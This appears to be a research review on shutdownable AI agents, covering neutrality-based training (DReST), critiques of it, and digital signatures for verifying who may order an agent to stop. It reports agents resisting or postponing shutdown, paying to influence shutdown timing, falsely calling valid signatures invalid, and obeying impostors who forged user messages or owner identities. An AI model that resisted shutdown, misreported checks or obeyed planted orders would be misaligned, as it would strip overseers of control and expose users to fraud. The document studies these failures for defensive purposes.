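Neutrality rules out interfering with the button only when doing so takes effort. If blocking it took no effort, the paperclip agent would make 1 paperclip in a one-hour run and 3 in a two-hour run whether or not it blocked the button, so either choice would be acceptable. Trammelling could therefore affect the agent's choice, and an agent that came to favour longer runs would block the button every time.

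Thornley thinks such cases are rare, because resisting shutdown nearly always uses some time, energy or computing power that the agent could have spent on its goal. One exception is an agent that builds its paperclip factory in the most convenient place, which happens to be on top of the only shutdown button. This agent isn't trying to resist, so several separate ways to stop it should be enough.

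Another exception is harder to deal with. The agent may think that if it blocks the button and survives into the second hour, it must be powerful, and so expect to make 10 paperclips in that hour. Blocking is then worse after one hour and better after two, so Neutrality doesn't settle the choice, and Neutrality+ favours blocking by 10 to 4. Thornley replies that surviving after hardly any effort would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would put hardly any effort into resisting. In Thornley's numbers, that small effort raises the agent's chance of a second hour from 10% to 10.01%.

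This reply works if weak efforts to disable the button fail, but not if one easy action, such as deleting a line from a script, reliably disables it. This is a reason to make interference difficult, which Thornley also recommends. Even a patchy aversion to resisting would help, since the agent would then count resistance as a drawback.

### Training agents to be neutral

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, introduced a reward for training such agents, called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST. The agent plays the same small game many times. It moves around a grid collecting coins, and can press a button that delays the end of the game. Its reward in game i is

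λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here c is the value of the coins the agent collects, m is the most it could have collected in a game of that length, a is how often it has already chosen that length, k is the number of lengths available, and λ is a number between 0 and 1.

Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent has played two games, both long. If it now collects everything it can, another long game earns 0.9 and a short one earns about 1.11. The agent would alternate if it could, but it can't see or remember its earlier choices, so the best it can do is choose at random. Dividing by m removes the advantage long games may have from offering more to collect. Thornley and colleagues proved that a policy that maximizes this reward over two or more games chooses evenly between the lengths and collects as much as possible in each.

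They tested the method on a single grid. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended it to neural networks and tested them on grids not used in training. They scored neutrality from 0, for always choosing the same length, to 1, for choosing evenly between two. Agents trained the ordinary way scored 0, while DReST agents scored about 0.75, equivalent to a steady split of about 78 to 22. The DReST agents also collected 74% of the coins available for their chosen length, compared with 64% to 67% for the ordinary agents. Cullen and colleagues suspect that choosing randomly kept the DReST agents from memorizing the training grids.

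The first tests on a language model, published in April 2026, gave a near-perfect neutrality score, but the order of the options had influenced some of the results. In October, an updated version of *Towards shutdownable agents* reported new tests on four models with the options in random order. Each model chose when to shut down and how good a piece of work to deliver. Neutrality was at most 0.06 with ordinary fine-tuning and between 0.65 and 0.88 with DReST. Even a perfectly balanced model would average about 0.90 on this measure. The models trained with DReST still almost always delivered the best work possible in the time they chose.

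A harder test checked whether the models would accept lower scores to influence when they were shut down, which they hadn't practised. In one question, a legal summary would score 3 if shutdown came early and 9 if it came late. The model could write a script to manage its running time, which would raise the chance of a late shutdown from 35% to 75% but lower the scores to 1 and 7. A neutral agent should refuse because the score falls in both cases, while a score maximizer should accept because the expected score rises from 5.1 to 5.5. In a second set of questions, the expected gain was never more than 0.6 points.

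| Share of answers that paid to influence shutdown | Main test, ordinary training | Main test, DReST | Small gains, ordinary training | Small gains, DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87.0% | 67.7% | 70.9% | 44.6% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98.4% | 93.4% | 90.7% | 73.4% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86.1% | 66.2% | 75.7% | 48.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.4% | 75.4% | 92.9% | 71.2% |

DReST moved every model in the right direction, and it did more than make their answers random, since random answers alone wouldn't push Qwen3-14B below 50%. The models still declined at least 92% of the time to pay for an action that also lowered the expected score. But a neutral agent would have scored zero in every column, and on the main test all four models paid in about two thirds of answers or more. The models are also small, and the questions were about hypothetical jobs. *ShutdownMod* (2026) offers a way to turn records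 of agents' work into tests of how they respond to shutdown.

### The cost in performance

Thorstad's other criticism is that neutral agents give up too much. In a game with a coin worth 2 in the short version and a coin worth 4 in the long version, an ordinary agent always delays the end and collects 4. A neutral agent delays it half the time and averages 3. If the better coin were worth 100, the neutral agent would average 51, and the loss grows without limit as that coin's value increases.

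The high scores for coin collecting don't resolve this, because they measure each agent only against the best possible result for the length it chose. Thorstad compares this reasoning to a tax dodger's argument that not paying is better whether or not he goes to jail, which ignores the fact that paying makes jail less likely.

Thornley's main reply is that the coin game is a training exercise. In real work every shutdown time remains possible, and an agent with Neutrality+ can still invest for the future. Suppose it can make $1 now, or nothing now and $3 later if it is still running. The first option scores 1 + 1 = 2 and the second scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests. It behaves like a person who makes plans even though they are sure that nothing they do will affect when they die.

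A neutral agent would also be reckless, as Thornley concedes. Suppose an agent can earn $1 honestly or steal $2, and will earn another $100 if it isn't shut down early. Honest work carries a 1% chance of early shutdown, and theft a 99% chance. The agent can expect to make $100 by working and $3 by stealing, yet if it is neutral it steals, because stealing leaves it a dollar richer whether it is shut down early or late. Thornley answers that people can shut the agent down and retrain it to dislike stealing. That answer is reasonable if people notice the theft and can afford the loss, but poor if a single mistake would be disastrous.

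Thorstad's criticism therefore still applies, but less strongly. A principal can reduce the drawback by deciding how long each job should run, so that the agent never has to seek more time. Whether the remaining drawback is worth accepting depends on how likely ordinary agents are to resist, which Thorstad thinks others have overestimated. Cullen and colleagues have yet to measure how much neutral agents achieve in total.

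### People who can't compare their options

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) argue for incomplete preferences on different grounds in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*. They study a machine that learns what a person wants from the person's choices, and can then act, do nothing, or leave the decision to the person. They prove that the machine will always accept supervision from a perfectly rational person. If the person sometimes makes mistakes, the machine will always accept supervision only if it also accounts for its uncertainty about what the person wants.

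Developers often train language models by asking people which of two answers is better, without letting them say they can't compare the two. Someone forced to choose between the egg and the album may pick the egg on Monday and the album on Tuesday. A machine that assumes complete preferences will conclude that this person is unreliable and have less reason to defer to them. Benavoli and colleagues therefore want the machine to allow for gaps in the person's preferences.

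This is a good argument for a better questionnaire, but it doesn't support POST directly, because the gaps are in the person's preferences, not the machine's. Benavoli and colleagues propose giving the shutdown order absolute priority, so that no amount of success at the task can make up for disobeying it. That violates continuity, the one axiom for which nobody has a money pump, so exploitation would put little pressure on the agent to abandon that priority.

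### If outsiders exploit the agent too

A neutral agent won't give anything up to block its shutdown button, but someone else could reward it for doing so. Suppose a dealer who profits from the paperclip agent's orders gives it two paperclips for blocking the button. Blocking then yields 2 paperclips after one hour and 4 after two, compared with 1 and 3 for leaving the button alone, so Neutrality requires the agent to block it. The October tests included similar choices, in which influencing shutdown improved the work at one or both shutdown times and made it worse at neither. The DReST models chose to influence shutdown 95% to 100% of the time. They did so at least 92% of the time when the improvement came with an earlier shutdown, so a competitor could also get the agent shut down by making it a similar offer.

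An outsider could also exploit the violation of independence. Before the purchasing agent knows which job is coming, a trader sells it a robot that will block the button during a big job, which hurts the work somewhat, and get someone to press the button during a small one. If the job turns out to be big, the trader charges a fee to cancel the robot. The agent has then paid twice and has no robot, like the person who paid to move a switch before a coin toss and paid again to move it back.

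An agent with foresight would see that it was going to cancel, and refuse to buy. But if it avoided the loss by following its original plan whatever happened, it would let the robot block the button. This result is awkward for Thornley, who relies on agents sticking to plans to explain why money pumps needn't complete agents' preferences. Petersen's rule avoids the problem because it never makes an agent carry out a costly plan to resist once the agent prefers not to.

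Whether an agent's preferences become complete also depends on how its developer responds to losses. Giving the agent a record of its past trades would stop a dealer from charging it to get its egg back, without changing its preferential gap between stopping and carrying on. Retraining the agent to maximize its total earnings could close that gap, because agents that run for longer usually earn more. The developer could avoid this by rewarding the agent for how much it earned compared with the most it could have earned in the same time, as DReST does with coins.

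## Deferring only to verified principals

An agent that obeys its principal's order to stop also needs a way to recognize its principal. If it obeys any order that sounds authoritative, outsiders can rob it or switch it off. If its developer trains it to distrust such orders, it may ignore its real principal. Digital signatures can help an agent tell real orders from forged ones without changing its goals, but only if the agent checks the signatures and acts on the result.

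### Obeying impostors and ignoring principals

The purchasing agent reads an email, apparently from the finance director, telling it to stop buying at once. A competitor could have sent an identical email. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) prove in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* that no policy handles both emails correctly. An agent that obeys such an email with probability p obeys the forgery with probability p and ignores the real order with probability 1 − p. The two error rates add up to 1, so an agent that obeys only 30% of these forgeries also ignores 70% of the real orders.

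This result applies only if the agent sees exactly the same thing in both cases. Any reliable clue about the sender would help, but the wording of a message is a poor clue. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian had a language model attack an email assistant based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The assistant's user had asked only for tasks such as summarizing the inbox. Emails that falsely claimed the user's permission got the assistant to send a reply less than 1% of the time. But when the attacker could revise its email after each failure, for up to 45 attempts, it succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios. Its most common trick was to forge an earlier message from the user. The successful emails also worked on three other models, 63% to 93% of the time.

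*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes similar failures in agents with their own email accounts and files. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break these agents. One researcher adopted the display name of an agent's owner. The agent noticed the switch in their existing conversation, but accepted the false identity in a new private one. It then deleted its memory files and handed over administrator access. Later, another researcher impersonated the owner to report a fake emergency, and the agent emailed a false accusation to all its contacts. Several earlier attempts to impersonate someone had failed, so these cases don't show how often impersonation works. The forged board documents in the newsroom shop exploited the same weakness.

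The owner's authority also protected this agent. After it published several researchers' names without permission, one of them pressed it to make amends until it agreed to leave the chat server. It promised to go for over an hour, but reversed its decision after a single message from its real owner. If the agent had learned to ignore everyone who claimed to be its owner, it would have lost this protection.

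### A key, a signature and a list of powers

A digital signature gives the agent a much better clue than a name or a tone of voice. The finance director has a private key, which is a secret number, and a matching public key that anyone may know. Software uses the private key to produce a signature for a particular message. Anyone with the public key can check the signature, and changing even one character of the message makes the check fail. A company could use signatures like this:

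1. Before the agent starts work, the company gives it the director's public key in a place where outsiders can't write.
2. The director signs the order. The signed text includes the task and the time, so nobody can reuse last week's order to stop this week's purchase.
3. Ordinary software, separate from the language model, checks the signature and the time.
4. The software looks up what the director may command. For example, the director may approve payments of up to £10,000, while the office manager may stop purchases but not approve payments.
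5. If the order passes both checks, the agent obeys it. Otherwise the agent carries on and reports the attempt.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) calls the third step authentication, which establishes who someone is, and the fourth authorization, which establishes what they may do. An agent needs both, because a genuine colleague can still ask for something they have no right to.

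Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested this with 100 email threads. In each, a colleague made one request that the user had authorized and another that would send a message outside the company without the user's approval. GPT-5.2 carried out the unauthorized request in 65% of the threads, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user stated explicitly that external messages needed approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two. A 12% rate is still high enough to justify enforcing the limits in software.

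South and colleagues also consider plain-language permissions too ambiguous to rely on alone. They suggest that a language model could turn the user's wishes into formal rules, which the user would review and ordinary software would enforce.

### Signed payments and ranked instructions

Much current work on signatures is about how agents can prove their authority to other people. South and colleagues propose that a user sign a "delegation token" that identifies the user and the agent, limits what the agent may do, and includes an expiry time or a way to revoke the permission. A shop could check the token before dealing with the agent. The design extends existing systems, such as the one that lets a calendar app read a traveller's itinerary from an airline.

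Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, applies this idea to shopping. *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes two signed records called mandates, one for the purchase and one for the payment. If the user is present, they sign for the final basket. Otherwise, they sign an "open" mandate in advance, with conditions such as a maximum price. The agent later finds a basket and signs a "closed" mandate for it. The shop and the payment provider check that this mandate meets the user's conditions. The agent can't use the same permission for a second basket unless the first has been rejected.

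AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker. It requires ordinary code to do the checks and doesn't allow a language model to run the screen where the user signs. It also recommends that open mandates expire as soon as the task allows, which limits how long an agent could keep spending after its user changes their mind.

Google has given AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops sign-in standards. PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* (2026) dates the announcement to 28 April. Mastercard contributed a companion system called Verifiable Intent that lets banks and shops check for themselves what a user approved. Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, warns that without a common standard, companies will build incompatible systems that describe a user's consent differently. This is already a risk because OpenAI and Stripe have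 their own protocol for agents' purchases, and Visa has one for identifying agents to shops.

*Provable Authority* (2026) proposes that a company keep a single record of authority for its employees and its AI agents. Before a payment, the system would check it against the agent's per-transaction and total spending limits, then issue a single-use credential.

Limits like these would stop a planted message from getting the agent to send £8,000 to a fraudster's account, but they wouldn't stop a dealer from talking it into paying £80 for a £60 chair if the user had allowed £80. Like a price floor in a shop's software, a mandate restricts what the agent can do without changing its preferences.

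Developers also train models to rank instructions by their source, as Guo and colleagues did with GPT-5-Mini. This requires no keys and is a sensible defence against orders planted in web pages. But unlike a signature, which is equally valid by any route, the ranking depends on real orders arriving by the right route. If a company's emergency stop reaches the agent through a tool's output, the lowest-ranked source, an agent that follows the ranking has good reason to ignore it.

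### Why this is a consistent policy

An agent that obeys genuine orders and ignores forged ones may look as if it can't decide whether it wants to stop. But one utility function can describe its preferences, as long as the outcomes include whether the order was genuine:

| | Carry on | Stop |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine order to stop | 0 | 4 |
| Forged order, or none | 10 | 4 |

An agent that maximizes this function stops when it knows an order to stop is genuine and continues when it knows the order is fake. Its preferences contain no cycle, so a trader can't use it as a money pump. If impostors start sending more convincing forgeries, the developer can improve the agent's checks without changing any of these numbers. Resisting outsiders therefore doesn't have to make the agent less deferential.

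Thorstad's definition of the shutdown problem fits this policy. Under it, agents should shut down on request in specified circumstances, because stopping isn't always desirable. A valid signature could be one of those circumstances.

The rule should require the agent to check every order. Suppose an order has a 50% chance of being genuine. Stopping is worth 4, and carrying on is worth 10 if the order is fake but 0 if it is genuine, because the developer penalizes disobedience. Carrying on without a check is then worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5. If the agent checks the signature first, it can expect 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 10 = 7, so it has a reason to check. But if the developer penalizes it only for disobeying orders it has verified, it can avoid the penalty by never checking, and carrying on is always worth 10.

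The agent in the table would also rather not receive a genuine order at all, since finishing is worth 10 and obeying only 4. Requiring a signature doesn't remove this motive, so the agent might, for example, try to keep the director from learning about a problem. Removing the motive would take a different measure, such as a preferential gap between stopping and carrying on.

Training may also fail to produce the intended policy. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian compared a Llama model with a version trained to resist planted instructions. When the user had authorized only reading, and an email falsely claimed that the assistant had permission to reply, the original model replied 54% of the time and the trained one 88%. Both replied nearly as often when the email didn't mention permission, so the false claim had little effect. The training hadn't taught the model to respect the limits its user had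 set.

### Stop orders with and without a check

In *ShutdownMod*, published in October 2026, Param Biyani and colleagues replayed records of programming work to seven models and inserted an order to stop. The records came from two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and from real developers' sessions. The researchers used 50 tasks from each source, six wordings of the order and ten insertion points, for a total of 63,000 tests across the seven models. They signed every order and told the model in advance how to identify the trusted operator's key. The model could stop, postpone, refuse or ask to have the signature checked.

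The models refused 0.8% of the orders on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% in the developers' sessions. Postponing the stop or carrying on with the work counted as a refusal.

The researchers had also run a version with no trusted operator, no signature and no way to check an order. They planted stop orders in 32 files and query results that each model read during its task, and the right response was to carry on. The table gives the results on Terminal-Bench. The planted orders all said that a human overseer had requested an emergency halt, so one column covers only genuine orders with that wording.

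| Model | Refused, check available | Refused, no check | Refused, no check, same wording as planted orders | Stopped by planted orders, no check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 0% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 0% | 12 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 0% | 5 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 0% | 5 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 4% | 1 of 32 |
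| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 18% | 0 of 32 |

When models couldn't check an order's source, the ones that refused the fewest genuine orders were mostly the easiest for an outsider to stop. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused only 4% of genuine orders but stopped for 26 of the 32 planted ones. Fable 5 stopped for one planted order but refused 23% of genuine ones. *ShutdownMod* concludes that agents without this check reduce one kind of failure by increasing the other.

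The trade-off looks much milder when genuine and planted orders have the same wording. Fable 5 then refused 4% of genuine orders and obeyed about 3% of planted ones. Those error rates add up to about 7%, far below the 100% that Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's theorem would require if the model could not tell the two apart. The genuine orders appeared at the end of the terminal's output and the planted ones inside files, and Fable 5 apparently used this difference to distinguish them. An attacker who could write directly to the terminal would remove that clue.

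Refusals fell sharply for most models when they could check the signature, but the signature may not explain the whole drop. In the signed version, the instructions also identified the trusted operator, and every order came with a reminder that the model could verify it. The scoring also differed. Without the check, any reply that didn't stop counted as a refusal, but with it, replies that neither stopped nor did any work did not.

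A fairer comparison is how often the models stopped. On Terminal-Bench, adding the check raised the stopping rate from 77.0% to 93.9% for Fable 5 and from 70.9% to 94.1% for Kimi K3. The rate fell from 93.3% to 71.5% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, largely because it neither stopped nor did any work in a fifth of its replies in the signed version. So the signed version helped most models, but by less than the refusal rates suggest, and it may have confused DeepSeek V4 Pro.

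Many models also obeyed without checking. On Terminal-Bench they stopped in 90.3% of the tests but verified the signature in only 46.8%, so they obeyed an unverified order in at least 43% of them. GPT-5.6 Sol stopped 99.7% of the time but verified only 6.9% of the orders, so it might also stop for an impostor. The researchers didn't test forged signatures, and they planted orders only in the version without a check, so there is no direct evidence yet that signatures help these models reject impostors.

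### Refusing a verified order

Some models confirmed that an order was genuine and still didn't stop. In the developers' sessions, 61% of refusals came after a successful check, compared with 25% on SWE-bench and 11% on Terminal-Bench. Refusing a verified order was rare overall. In the developers' sessions, Qwen, the worst case, refused 5.4% of the orders it had verified, and four of the seven models refused none.

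On SWE-bench, Kimi K3 verified a scheduled shutdown and then postponed it because it had not yet submitted a finished fix. Other cases were probably mistakes. In nearly a fifth of the refusals from the developers' sessions that the researchers could classify, the agent said it accepted the order but chose the command for postponing it.

Doubts about an order's source are harder to interpret. On Terminal-Bench, 39% of refusals called the order suspicious. Most of these came from Qwen, and few involved running the check that would have shown whether the order was genuine. Across all the tests, agents claimed in about 20 replies that the signature was invalid, although the researchers had signed every order properly. These may be honest errors. But an agent that wants to finish its task has a motive to make this error, and its principal would have trouble telling an honest error from a motivated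 one.

The safest remedy is for the software that confirms a signature to also end the agent's process, so that stopping doesn't depend on the agent's judgement. In *ShutdownMod*, the model still had to choose to stop after a successful check. A company would still need the agent's cooperation for corrections such as "buy the cheaper chairs", and it would need to keep the agent from tampering with the software. *ShutdownMod* didn't test whether models try to prevent an order from being sent.

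### Stolen keys and deceived principals

A signature proves that somebody used the key, but not who. If a thief steals the office manager's key, the damage depends on what that key allows. If it can approve purchases of up to £500 each and £2,000 a week, a company that notices the theft and revokes the key within the week will lose at most £2,000. If the key can only stop purchases, the thief can leave the agent idle, which is annoying but usually cheaper.

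The most dangerous power is appointing new principals, because a thief could use it to take over the agent permanently. The impostor in *Agents of Chaos* gained this power with only a display name. A company could require two people to sign any change to the list of principals, so that one stolen key wouldn't be enough.

Signatures also fail if someone deceives the real principal. A fraudster who can't fool the purchasing agent may email the finance director instead, and the director may sign the payment to the new bank account, which gives the agent a valid order. South and colleagues warn that people who get too many approval requests start granting them without proper review, so asking the director to sign every small purchase could make this fraud easier. Spending limits can let the agent make routine purchases without a signature, leaving the director fewer requests to read carefully.

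If the agent knows that the dealer has never used the new account before, it can also say so and ask the director to confirm. This is compatible with deference as long as the director has the last word. If the agent is ordered to stop, it should generally stop first and raise its doubts afterwards, since the company can restart it if the order was a mistake.

### Disputes and emergencies

Two genuine principals may give conflicting orders. If the purchasing manager signs an order to continue and the finance director signs an order to stop, both signatures pass the check. Ranking principals settles some disputes but doesn't help with two managers of the same rank.

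A simple rule for stop orders is that any authorized principal can stop the agent, and only someone more senior can overrule them. Permission to use an agent can reasonably depend on just one valid authorization. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a system in which people keep their access to a shared agent as long as at least one independent authorization remains valid, so one manager's departure doesn't cut off everyone else. If stop orders worked that way, a single manager who disagreed could keep a faulty agent running. The drawback of letting any authorized principal stop the agent is that one stubborn manager, or a thief with one manager's key, can halt everyone's work.

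Urgent orders that nobody can verify are the hardest case. While travelling without the key, the director might learn that a supplier is a fraud and phone the office to have the agent stopped. Suppose an hour's pause costs the company £50, and ignoring a real warning costs £5,000. Pausing is then worthwhile if the warning has more than a 1% chance of being real.

But outsiders can exploit an agent that pauses readily. A competitor who sends 20 fake warnings a day would cost the company £1,000 a day if the agent paused for an hour each time. The chance that a given warning was real could also fall below 1%, and the agent would then do better to ignore them all, including the director's. The company could have the agent pause once and call the director on a number it already has. If the director doesn't answer, the agent must again weigh the risk of obeying an impostor against the risk of ignoring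 its principal.
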